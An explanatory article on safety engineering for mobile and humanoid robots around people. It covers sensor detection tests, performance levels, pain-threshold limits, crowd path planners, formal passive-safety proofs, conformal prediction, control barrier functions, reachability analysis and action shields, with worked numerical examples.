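Published measurements of detection failures are scarce. Memmesheimer and colleagues tested the park-cleaning robot's depth camera with objects representing a standing five-year-old, a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole and the leg of a charcoal grill. They made these objects because existing ones represent adults, not children or walking aids. The robot detected the objects in most instances, but the camera missed the grill leg, a chrome pipe 1.1 cm thick. One miss isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it suggests that thin, shiny objects deserve testing in hospitals, which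 have many drip stands and bed rails.

The same team tested another cleaning robot at the top of a staircase in an underpass at Ulm's main station. It detected the edge with its laser scanner and stopped. The scanner's aim is critical because a horizontal beam passes over a descending staircase. A robot that works near stairs needs a sensor aimed at the floor far enough ahead that the robot can stop before its front wheels reach the edge.

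A robot has to slow down at a blind corner because the wall blocks the view of its onboard sensors, however good they are. Suppose a person can appear 1 m in front of it. With a 0.3-second reaction time and braking at 1.0 m/s², the robot can travel at about 1.1 m/s and still stop before reaching someone who stands still. If the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, its speed must be no more than about 0.26 m/s for it to stop before they meet. Few operators would accept a robot that took every blind corner that slowly, so they may prefer a route with fewer of them.

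### Performance level d

Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its performance level, from a to e. Level d corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that could prevent the robot from stopping when it should.

At the weaker end of level d, one robot running continuously would have a dangerous failure about once in 114 years. An operator running 1,000 level d robots around the clock should expect between about one and nine such failures a year. Most would probably hurt nobody, because an injury also requires someone to be in the robot's way before staff find the fault.

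The rating applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Siemens emergency stop on conventional machinery. The button and its checks contribute 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and the two switches that cut the power 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, which meets level e. If one of these parts were much less reliable than the others, improving the others would barely change the total.

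Performance level covers only faults in the safety equipment, so it leaves out most of the problems described above. A scanner has not failed in this sense if its beam passes under a table top, if a person walks into the robot while the scanner is correctly stopping it, or if the owner drew the field too short. A buyer who reads "level d" on a data sheet still has to ask what the sensor can detect, how long the field is and how the robot brakes when fully loaded.

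### When the robot touches someone

Some contact is likely however good the scanner is, so designers also limit how hard a robot may hit a person. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets its limits at the onset of pain. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the specification treats impact and pinching separately. The force of an impact rises quickly and then falls, while the force of pinching builds slowly and remains after the robot has stopped. Mobile robots could pinch people too. The underpass cleaner, for instance, turns on the spot and leaves only about 60 cm between itself and the wall.

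Force and pressure need separate limits. A push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kg, exerts a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre if a soft bumper spreads it over 20 cm², but 100 newtons per square centimetre if it acts through a corner with an area of 1 cm².

The evidence for pain limits comes from tests on volunteers. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) used a purpose-built collision device to measure pain thresholds in 90 Korean men, three times at each of 15 places on the body. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) pressed slowly on 29 body parts of 40 healthy men, which is closer to pinching than to a collision. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on 37 people and found that its results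 differed considerably from earlier ones because the studies had used different contact conditions.

That last study used the 75th percentile of its fitted distribution of pain thresholds for the comparison. If a manufacturer adopted that value as a limit, about three quarters of people would feel pain before the robot reached it. This may be tolerable for healthy workers if pain begins well before injury, as Park and colleagues assume, but that assumption is harder to defend for a frail patient who bruises easily. Pain limits also don't account for falls. A push too gentle to hurt can still knock over someone with a walking frame, and the fall may injure them more than the push does.

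Memmesheimer and colleagues measured contact force by driving the park-cleaning robot into instruments that compress like human tissue. The robot's target speed was 0.3 metres per second, and it exceeded the acceptable force in its faster, remotely controlled mode. HOSBOT's speed limit at Utrecht was 1.1 metres per second. At that speed, the park-cleaning robot would have more than 13 times the kinetic energy it has at 0.3. Few delivery robots could rely on gentle contact alone for safety at their normal speeds.

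Detecting the contact and backing away reduces the harm. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes a wheeled base that did both in about a tenth of a second in collision tests using a 10 kg weight in place of a leg. Padding lowers the force further, but the softer blow takes longer to detect. The researchers therefore used a bumper that a magnet holds fully extended until something knocks it loose, which makes a light touch easier to detect.

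### Legged robots can fall when they stop

Cutting the power is the standard emergency response for most machines, but it can injure someone if the machine is a two-legged robot in mid-stride, which falls over when it loses power, unlike a wheeled robot on a level floor. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore argues that a humanoid's emergency stop has to hand over to a backup controller that keeps the robot balanced. The paper trains a neural network to predict, moment by moment, whether the robot could stop without falling.

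Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes between workstations. A light curtain across the open side of the cell detects anyone who enters, and a safety controller then sends the robot a stop command by radio. The robot has to come to a standstill without losing its balance, and stopping too abruptly can topple it. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down first.

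The robot itself took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, and the worst case for the whole chain was about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time. The team also cut communication with the robot in four ways, three times each, and it stopped without falling in all 12 trials. This is a good start, but a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28% chance of completing 12 trials without a fall.

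More trials would help, but the larger problem is that nobody has established a failure rate for the software that keeps the robot standing. The engineers can calculate failure rates for the light curtain and the safety controller, but this software runs on an ordinary computer that is not safety-rated. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the complete system reaches a given performance level.

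Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, repeatedly made a 42 kg humanoid robot fall by cutting its power, tripping it and making it slip. The unprotected robot was severely damaged after one or two dynamic falls, but it completed more than thirty when fitted with pads of a soft material that stiffens on impact. When the team pushed the robot over, the peak pressure on the floor was 122.8 megapascals without the pads and 71.6 with them.

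In a test closer to hitting a person, the robot's arm struck a punching bag. The pads cut the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. That is still 800 newtons per square centimetre, eight times the pressure in the sharp-corner example above. A punching bag is a poor substitute for a skull, and the arm struck at a set speed without the weight of a falling robot behind it. These results show that padding helps, but not that it makes a fall onto a person safe.

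A robot can also learn to fall in a way that protects itself. In simulation, the controller in *SafeFall* (2025) reduced the peak contact force with the ground by 68.3% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk, partly by rotating the body and putting out an arm to protect the head and hands. But that arm could hit someone standing beside the robot. A falling humanoid can reach people within roughly its own height, and further if it was already walking towards them. The safest precaution at present is to keep people out of that area.

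## Planning a path among moving people

A planner is meant to keep the robot clear of people so that an emergency stop is only a last resort. Several times a second, it chooses how fast the robot should drive and in which direction. The main planning methods differ in their assumptions about what people will do next.

A single encounter is enough to compare them. A robot and a person approach each other head-on, each moving at 1 m/s, starting with their centres 4 m apart. They touch when their centres are 0.8 m apart, so the gap between them is 3.2 m. It closes at 2 m/s, so they collide after 1.6 seconds if neither changes course.

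### The dynamic window approach

*Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) describes a planner that searches pairs of forward and turning speeds, each of which would carry the robot along a circular arc. The planner considers only the pairs that the motors can reach in the next fraction of a second, which form the "dynamic window". It discards any pair at which the robot could not stop before the nearest obstacle on its arc. It scores the rest by progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle, and the robot uses the best pair until the next cycle.

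The method worked well on RHINO, a robot that drove safely among people at up to 95 cm per second. But as Fraichard (2007) points out in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, the method treats every obstacle as stationary.

Suppose the robot in the example brakes at 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 m to stop. The stopping rule then treats driving straight on as safe until the free space has shrunk to 0.5 m, which happens after 1.35 seconds. If the robot brakes at that point and the person keeps walking, they collide about 0.27 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 0.73 m/s. The distance score may make the robot swerve sooner, but the stopping rule doesn't require it. In *Predictive Collision Avoidance for the Dynamic Window Approach*, Missura and Bennewitz propose a version of the method that also accounts for the motion of other objects.

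The museum guide robots RHINO, Minerva and Robox used the original method in crowded exhibitions without any noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectures that this was only because visitors avoided the robots, which could have hit people if the visitors had been blind. He offers no experiment to support this, but his conjecture is a good reason not to treat a robot's safety record in museums as evidence that it would be safe in a hospital ward where some patients cannot see it or step aside.

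### Velocity obstacles

Fiorini and Shiller, in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, assume instead that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. Their planner treats the robot as a point and enlarges the person by the robot's radius, which in the example gives a circle of radius 0.8 m. It then draws the two lines from the robot that just touch the circle.

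The robot and the person will collide if the robot's velocity relative to the person points into the cone between the two lines. Adding the person's own velocity to every velocity in this cone gives the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities the robot must not choose. With several people, the robot must choose a velocity that is outside all their velocity obstacles and that its motors can reach in time.

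In the example, each line makes an angle of arcsin(0.8/4), or about 11.5°, with the line between the centres. If the robot turns by an angle θ and keeps its speed, its relative velocity has a forward part of 1 + cos θ and a sideways part of sin θ. The relative velocity therefore points only θ/2 away from the person's centre, so the robot has to turn about 23° to just miss the person. A turn of about 32° would leave a gap of 0.3 m.

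The assumption of constant velocity suits Fiorini and Shiller's demonstration, in which an automated car crosses motorway traffic to reach an exit, better than it suits a hospital corridor, where a nurse may turn into a ward without warning. They recalculate at regular intervals to allow for such changes, but this helps only if the robot still has time to turn.

### Sharing the avoidance

Problems also arise when both parties try to avoid each other. Two robots using velocity obstacles both swerve, and each then calculates that its old path is free because the other has moved off it. Both return to their old paths, which puts them back on a collision course, and they swerve again.

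van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, stop this oscillation by having each party do half the work. Each robot chooses the average of its current velocity and one outside the other's velocity obstacle. They prove that two robots following this rule will not collide or oscillate, provided that they pass each other on the same side. In the example, each party now turns only about 11.5°.

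A later method, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), also gives the robot half the responsibility for avoiding a collision. For each neighbour, it finds the smallest change in relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time, and the robot makes at least half of that change. Each neighbour therefore rules out all velocities on one side of a straight line, so a computer can quickly find the best remaining velocity even with many neighbours.

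The proof applies only to robots that run the same program, so it doesn't cover encounters between a robot and a person. The table shows what happens in the example if both keep their speed and neither corrects course after the first turn.

| Robot | Person | Smallest distance between centres | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight | Goes straight | 0 m | Collision after 1.60 s |
| Turns 23° | Goes straight | 0.80 m | Just miss |
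| Turns 11.5° to its right | Turns 11.5° to their right | 0.80 m | Just miss |
| Turns 11.5° | Goes straight | 0.40 m if they could overlap | Collision after 1.65 s |
| Turns 11.5° to its right | Turns 11.5° to their left | 0 m | Collision after 1.63 s |

If the person is looking at a phone and goes straight on, the robot's half share delays the collision by only a twentieth of a second. The robot can correct its course once it detects that the person hasn't turned, but the longer it waits, the more it has to turn. The total turn needed is about 27° after half a second and about 35° after a full second.

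The last row describes two people who keep stepping the same way as they try to pass each other. Van den Berg and colleagues prevent this between robots by having each choose the permitted velocity closest to its current one, so both pass on the same side. But in a perfectly head-on meeting, left and right are equally close, so the rule doesn't determine which side to choose. A person may also follow a local habit of keeping left or right that the robot's program doesn't include.

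The shares need not be equal. In van den Berg and colleagues' general version, an engineer can make the robot responsible for all of the avoidance, in which case it uses the ordinary velocity obstacle and makes the 23° turn. This setting seems better around patients, since a person who also steps aside gets more room, unless they step into the robot's new path.

### When a collision is already inevitable

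A collision can become unavoidable well before the robot touches anyone. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot will eventually collide whatever it does.

Suppose the corridor in the example is too narrow for the two to pass and the person never stops. The robot can escape only by braking and then backing away at the person's speed. At 1 m/s², it takes 2 seconds to brake and reach that speed in reverse, during which the free space shrinks by 2 m. Once less than 2 m remains, a collision is inevitable. The robot reaches that point after 0.6 seconds, one second before contact. If a closed door is behind the robot, it may have no escape even at the start.

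Fraichard uses such examples to derive three requirements for a safe planner. The planner must account for how quickly the robot can brake and turn, how other objects will move, and what will happen arbitrarily far into the future. The dynamic window approach fails the second requirement. Velocity obstacles meet the first two but usually fail the third, because in practice planners ignore collisions beyond a set time. An automated wheelchair that used velocity obstacles in the concourse of Ulm's central station had this limitation.

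Meeting all three among people is impossible because nobody knows where people will go. If a planner prepares for every possible movement, it must assume that a person walking at 1.6 metres per second could be anywhere within 8 metres after five seconds. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) explains that the places a person could reach eventually fill the whole building, so every state counts as an inevitable collision state. A planner can avoid this by assigning probabilities to the movements, but it can then only reduce the risk of collision.

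Fraichard recommends "passive motion safety", a weaker guarantee that a robot can meet. If a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. In the narrow corridor, this requires 1.5 m of free space, because the robot travels 0.5 m while braking and the person walks 1 m in that time. If everyone followed the rule, nobody would collide. But a patient with poor balance can still be hurt by walking into a stationary robot.

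### A proof and its assumptions

Passive safety is simple enough to prove mathematically. Mitsch, Ghorbal, Vogelbacher and Platzer prove it in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* for a controller based on the dynamic window approach, adapted to moving obstacles. They describe the robot's decisions and physical motion in one model and use a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The proof covers every possible run of the model, not only the situations that someone tries in a test.

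The robot may accelerate or choose a new arc only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than:

v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration, V the obstacle's maximum speed and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The third allows for the robot speeding up and the obstacle approaching before the next decision. If the distance to the obstacle is too short, the robot brakes along its current arc.

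The proof is by induction. A moving robot is in a safe position if its distance from the obstacle exceeds the first two terms. If this condition holds at the start of a decision cycle, it still holds at the end, whichever permitted action the robot takes and whichever way the obstacle moves. Since the robot starts at rest, the condition holds in every cycle.

With all speeds at 1 m/s, acceleration and braking at 1 m/s² and a decision every 0.05 seconds, the formula gives a distance of 1.70 m. For a stationary obstacle, the distance is about 0.6 m. The paper's list of example distances for moving obstacles repeats the stationary values by mistake. In the head-on encounter, the robot must start braking after about 0.75 seconds, and it stops before the person reaches it.

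The guarantee depends on the values the engineer enters. The proof does not cover someone who runs at 3 metres per second when V is 1, or a person the sensors fail to detect. The paper also extends the proof to cover some imperfections. An error in the robot's position adds to the required distance. If the brakes might deliver only half their rated force, the distance in the example rises from 1.70 m to 3.30 m.

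Passive safety also allows a robot to stop right in front of someone who has no room to stop. The paper therefore proves a stronger property, "passive friendly safety", which leaves the other party enough space to react and brake. If a person needs half a second to react and then slows at 2 m/s², the robot must keep an extra 0.75 m of distance, for a total of 2.45 m. The stronger property seems closer to what a hospital needs, although a patient pushing a walking frame may take longer to stop than the engineer assumed.

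These distances limit the robot's speed. The robot may drive at up to 0.77 m/s when the nearest moving obstacle is 1.25 m away, as in a corridor, but at only 0.12 m/s when it is 0.25 m away, as in a doorway. A stationary door frame at 0.25 m would allow 0.61 m/s, so a planner that distinguishes door frames from people saves a lot of time. The paper includes a proof for obstacles with different maximum speeds.

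Even a robot that never moves would be passively safe, so Mitsch and his co-authors prove separately that their robot can get through a crossing. To do so, they have to assume that the other party never stops there, which would not hold for two colleagues chatting in a doorway.

### The freezing robot problem

Cautious planners often get stuck in crowds. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem. *Frozone* (2020) describes it as a robot halting or wavering indefinitely because its planner calculates that every possible velocity may lead to a collision.

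One cause is uncertainty that grows with time. Suppose a person 0.5 m wide walks down the middle of a corridor 2.4 m wide, and the forecast allows them to drift 0.3 m to either side for each second ahead. After three seconds, the area they might occupy is 2.3 m wide. That leaves only 5 cm on each side, so the planner treats the corridor as blocked, even though people regularly pass each other there.

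*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk. If three people are walking abreast, a perfect forecast of their present course may show no gap. They would make room if the robot approached, but a forecast that ignores the robot's effect on them will miss this. A dense crowd can also hide the walls and other landmarks that the robot uses to work out its position, so it may get lost too.

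A frozen robot blocks the way. It also puts pressure on operators to shrink the safety margins until it moves again, which may be more dangerous than the obstruction.

### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause's answer was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's as one joint problem. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) sets out the mathematics. The planner begins with a range of likely paths for each person and for the robot, based on their movements so far and the robot's goal. It then multiplies the probability of each combination by an interaction term for each person:

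ψ = ∏ (1 − exp(−d²/(2γ)))

The product runs over all the time steps in the forecast. At each step, d is the distance between the robot and the person, and γ sets how much room they tend to leave each other. With γ at 0.32 square metres, the factor is 0.22 at a distance of 0.4 m, 0.63 at 0.8 m and 0.98 at 1.6 m. If the two paths meet at the same moment, the factor is zero and the planner rules out that combination.

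The most probable combination of paths is usually one in which everybody gives way a little. In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017), the robot follows its own path from that combination until the next observation, then recalculates. If the three people walking abreast don't make room, their latest positions make that combination less probable, and the robot can change its plan.

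This resembles the half share in reciprocal avoidance, but uses a probability instead of a fixed rule, and it has a similar weakness. The interaction term is the same for everyone, so the planner may predict that a patient on crutches will step aside as readily as a nurse. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* instead uses recordings of pedestrians to learn how people interact. That should produce more natural paths, but recordings of people walking among other people may not show how they react to a robot.

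A planner that relies on people to give way needs testing with real people, because simulated pedestrians give way only if someone programs them to. The robot must also be able to stop if it moves toward a gap that it predicts will open and the gap stays closed.

Other planners try to avoid freezing without a joint forecast. *Frozone* identifies the pedestrians likely to trap the robot and steers it around the area where this would happen. *DenseCAvoid* (2020) feeds predictions of pedestrians' movements into a learned navigation policy and reports up to 48% fewer cases of freezing, which leaves about half of them even in the best case. According to *Frozone*, avoiding freezing completely is difficult in crowds beyond a certain density unless people cooperate.

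### Conformal prediction

Robots freeze partly because their forecast regions are larger than necessary. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the size of these regions from past forecast errors.

Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded walks that were not used to train the forecasting program. For each walk, the program predicts where the person will be one second later, and the engineer measures how far off it was. To cover 90% of cases, the engineer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, say 0.4 m. The planner then keeps the robot out of a circle with a radius of 0.4 m around each new forecast. If the next walk comes from the same source as the recorded ones, there is at least a 90% chance that the person will be inside the circle.

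This holds for any forecasting program, although a bad one produces larger circles. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds such regions into a planner and proves that the planner is safe with a probability chosen by the user. The paper demonstrates the planner on a simulated car at a junction full of pedestrians.

The 90% applies to each forecast separately. If a planner uses ten forecasts and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten people stay inside their circles is only about 35%. Raising each forecast to 99% guarantees at least 90% for all ten together, but the circles grow and the robot may freeze again. The 90% is also an average over everyone. If 5% of the people in a corridor are running children, the circles could miss every one of them and still cover 90% of people overall.

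The condition that new walks must resemble the recorded ones is hard to meet, because people recorded in an empty corridor may walk differently once a robot is in it. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) therefore updates the regions from the movements the robot has just observed, without needing earlier recordings. When a forecast misses, later regions become larger. This helps if a crowd gradually speeds up, but the first miss may already lead to a collision. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) adds a backup controller that takes over in unfamiliar conditions.

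### Results for learned crowd navigation

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give these adaptive estimates to a learned navigation policy along with its other observations. They limit unsafe behaviour during training so that the policy learns to use the estimates. In conditions like those in training, the robot reached its goal in 96.93% of runs, with less than a third as many collisions as earlier methods, and crossed people's future paths less than half as often. The policy also held up better than the earlier methods when pedestrians changed speed, followed different rules of movement or walked in groups.

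However, the coverage guarantee applies only to the forecasts, not the robot's actions. Lindemann and colleagues' planner has to stay out of the regions, but a learned policy only receives them as input and can still drive into one, so its collision rate has to be measured in tests.

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces the circles with ellipses, which can allow more room in the direction where a forecast is less certain without taking up as much space on the other sides. It compares its planner with GenSafeNav, an existing planner.

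| | GenSafeNav | Ellipse-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97.28% | 97.76% |
| Collision rate | 2.72% | 2.24% |
| Navigation time | 17.51 s | 16.98 s |
| Path length | 17.11 m | 16.66 m |

For both planners, successes and collisions add up to 100%, so every failure was a collision and no run timed out. Freezing was evidently not the problem here. In 1,000 runs with each planner, the improvement would be about five fewer collisions, which could easily be due to chance.

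A collision rate of 2.24% is one collision in about 45 trips. A hospital robot that made 50 such trips a day would hit something or someone about once a day, unless its protective field stopped it first.

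## Software checks that override unsafe commands

A learned navigation policy can steer into people even when it has a good forecast of where they will walk. A safety filter is a program between the policy and the motors that checks each command and alters or blocks those it calculates to be unsafe. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a filter that can be used with any controller and determines in real time whether the vehicle can carry out the proposed command or needs a different one.

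Engineers put the filter last because they cannot tell by inspecting a neural network what it will do in every situation. The filter is a much simpler calculation, and they can often prove some of its properties. Weekly and Bayen (2026) argue in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* that only such a layer can give the whole system a known worst case. They have a reason to favour these filters because they are presenting software to compute them, but their argument seems sound. Engineers can also retrain the network without redoing the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the network.

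The scanner's protective field also overrides the policy, usually by stopping the robot. A filter can instead slow or turn the robot, which interrupts its work less. However, most filters run on an ordinary computer and depend on the navigation software's estimates, so they cannot replace the separate stop circuit.

### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. An engineer first writes a function h of the robot's state x, which includes its position and perhaps its speed. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy:

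ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The simplest choice for α(h) is a constant times h. The robot may then reduce its margin quickly while the margin is large, but only slowly when the margin is small. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) explains that h may then fall no faster than an exponential curve, which approaches zero without reaching it.

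Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter picks the one nearest to the policy's command:

minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u is the command sent to the motors. For most robot models, ḣ changes linearly with u, so the filter solves a small quadratic program, which a computer can do many times a second. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

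For example, a robot might have to stay at least 0.4 m from a wall, with the filter setting its speed directly. If d is the distance to the wall in metres, then h = d − 0.4. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at rate v, so with α = 1 per second the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.4. The table shows the result when the policy keeps commanding 0.7 m/s.

| Distance to wall | h | Fastest permitted approach | Robot's actual motion |
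|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s | Approaches at 0.7 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | Approaches at 0.2 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | Stands still |
| 0.3 m | −0.1 m | None | Backs away at 0.1 m/s |

The last row shows that the same condition makes the robot head back if sensor noise or a push moves it out of the safe set. Ames and colleagues prove this. They also prove that a robot obeying the condition never leaves the set unless something else moves it out.

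The filter removes only the dangerous part of a command. Suppose the robot can move in any direction and the policy commands 1 m/s at 60° to the line towards the wall, which gives 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.87 m/s along it. At a distance of 0.6 m, the filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the robot keeps moving along the wall instead of stopping.

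If a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the filter has to account for their speed too. When the two are 1.2 m apart, the robot has to back away at 0.2 m/s, which requires free space behind it. A larger α would let the robot come closer before the filter acts, which suits an empty warehouse aisle better than a hospital ward.

### Adding the braking distance

The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly, but a heavy robot can't. At 1.9 m from the wall, the simple filter permits 1.5 m/s. With a heavy load or a wet floor, the robot might brake at only 0.5 m/s² and would then need 2.25 m to stop. Even if it braked fully starting 1.9 m away, it would hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

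To obey the simple condition at that speed, the robot would have to slow at 1.5 m/s², three times what its brakes can manage, so the optimisation has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines when safety conflicts with the motors' limits in this way. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) explains that h may correctly describe where the obstacles are but still be useless as a barrier function if the robot cannot react strongly enough. The engineer then has to find a smaller safe set.

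Subtracting the braking distance gives such a set:

h = d − 0.4 − v²/(2b)

Here b is the braking deceleration. The command is now an acceleration a, with braking as a negative value, and h changes at the rate −v − v·a/b. The condition therefore becomes:

a ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1)

For a robot moving at 1 m/s with b at 0.5 m/s² and α still at 1 per second, this gives:

| Distance to wall | h | What the filter requires |
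|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | 1.0 m | The robot may hold its speed |
| 1.9 m | 0.5 m | Brake at 0.25 m/s² or more |
| 1.4 m | 0 m | Brake fully, at 0.5 m/s² |

From 1.4 m, the robot travels 1 m while braking and stops 0.4 m from the wall. When h is at least zero, the filter never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, so the optimisation always has a solution. A real design would also subtract the distance the robot covers before its brakes respond.

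### Which states can still be saved

The braking formula is cautious because it ignores steering. A robot too close to a pillar to stop may still be able to steer around it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates exactly which states allow the robot to avoid a collision by braking, steering or both, even if disturbances such as wind or another vehicle act in the worst way the model allows. The remaining states are closely related to the inevitable collision states that Fraichard and Asama described.

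The method gives each state a value, which is the smallest margin the robot will have from then on if it makes the best choices and the disturbance is as bad as possible. A computer divides the possible states into a grid and uses the present margin as each cell's starting value. It then works backwards in small time steps. For each cell, it finds where the best command and the worst disturbance would lead, and lowers the cell's value if the next cell's value is lower. If a state's final value is negative, a violation is unavoidable from that state. A filter can leave the policy alone while the value is well above zero and take over when it gets close to zero.

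The grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state, as the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) points out. With 51 points per quantity, the grid has about 133,000 points for three quantities and 6.8 million for four. Weekly and Bayen's solver takes about 9 milliseconds to solve a two-vehicle chase described by three quantities, but 222 milliseconds for one described by four, which is too slow for a control loop that runs 30 times a second.

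With 31 points per quantity, the larger problem takes only 16 milliseconds. But in a room 10 m across, the points would be a third of a metre apart, which is nearly as large as the 0.4 m margin in the example. A wheeled robot needs four quantities for its position, heading and speed. Adding the position and velocity of one pedestrian doubles that to eight, and a grid with 31 points for each would have about 850 billion points.

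Engineers have often avoided the problem by calculating the values once, before the robot starts work. This doesn't suit a corridor where someone may park a bed an hour later. Weekly and Bayen warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the obstacles change. For more than four quantities, they recommend splitting up the calculation or learning an approximation.

### Learned filters

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains neural networks on precomputed reachability solutions. The safety value can never exceed the current distance to an obstacle, so some of the networks learn only how much to subtract from that distance. The term v²/(2b) above is a handwritten version of the same subtraction. Even a very inaccurate network of this kind cannot classify a detected obstacle as free space, but if it subtracts too little, the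 robot may start braking too late.

Derajić handles several pedestrians by calculating a value for each pairing of the robot with a person, then combining the values. Another of his methods replaces the grid with a search over extreme commands and handles up to 13 quantities. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) uses a 36-quantity model of the four-legged Unitree Go2. A grid for that model would need 69 billion cells even with only two points per quantity.

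In the second of these works, the Go2 had to jump a 25 cm gap. A filter that only avoided danger rarely let the robot finish, since the safest response to a gap is not to jump. A filter that required it to reach the far side often got it there but left it liable to fall on landing. The filter that worked best required the robot to cross, land safely and stay safe.

All these filters need an explicit description of the hazard, but some hazards are hard to express as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced latent safety filters, which work from camera images instead. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers called a latent state. A second network predicts how this state would change after each possible action, and a third classifies each state as a failure or not. The filter learns its reachability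 values from these predictions, so the robot doesn't need to crash during this training.

Such filters normally use a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change it by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. The filter measures how similar the predicted state is to the image and takes over if the two are too similar. The team chooses the threshold with conformal prediction, the method that uses past errors to set the size of forecast regions. This controls how often the similarity measure misses a failure, but it does not guarantee that the learned filter will prevent one.

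AnySafe tested its backup controller on a simulated car that moved at a constant 1 m/s and could avoid a forbidden area only by steering. The runs started from 250 states that were safe according to a grid calculation. The controller kept the car out of the area in 92.4% of runs, compared with 98.8% for a version that received the car's true position. The car therefore entered the area in 19 runs, although a perfect controller would have avoided it in all of them. The physical test used an arm fixed to a table to sweep sweets with a brush, so it provides little evidence about a robot moving through a corridor. The method also adapts only to images like those in its training data.

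The encoder may discard information that the filter needs. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have nearly the same latent state, the filter has to accept both or refuse both. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that a robot can behave unsafely when the latent state doesn't reveal the hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) finds that a poor encoding can also make a filter too cautious. At the same rate of missed hazards, a filter whose encoder learned only from safety labels refused about half as many safe actions as two other filters. An encoder trained to help a robot plan may therefore be a poor basis for a safety filter.

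### Shields for separate actions

Some policies choose from a short list of actions, such as moving forward 25 cm, turning left, turning right and stopping. For these policies, a shield blocks individual actions, because there is no speed to adjust to the nearest permitted value.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build shields automatically from a simplified model of the surroundings and rules about what must never happen. A program checks the situations in the model and marks every action that could eventually force the robot to break a rule. Suppose the floor is divided into squares and the rule is to stay off the staircase. If the floor is slippery and a forward step sometimes carries the robot two squares, the shield must forbid stepping toward the stairs from two squares away as well as from the square next to them. When the policy picks a forbidden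 action, the shield can replace it or let the policy choose again from the allowed actions.

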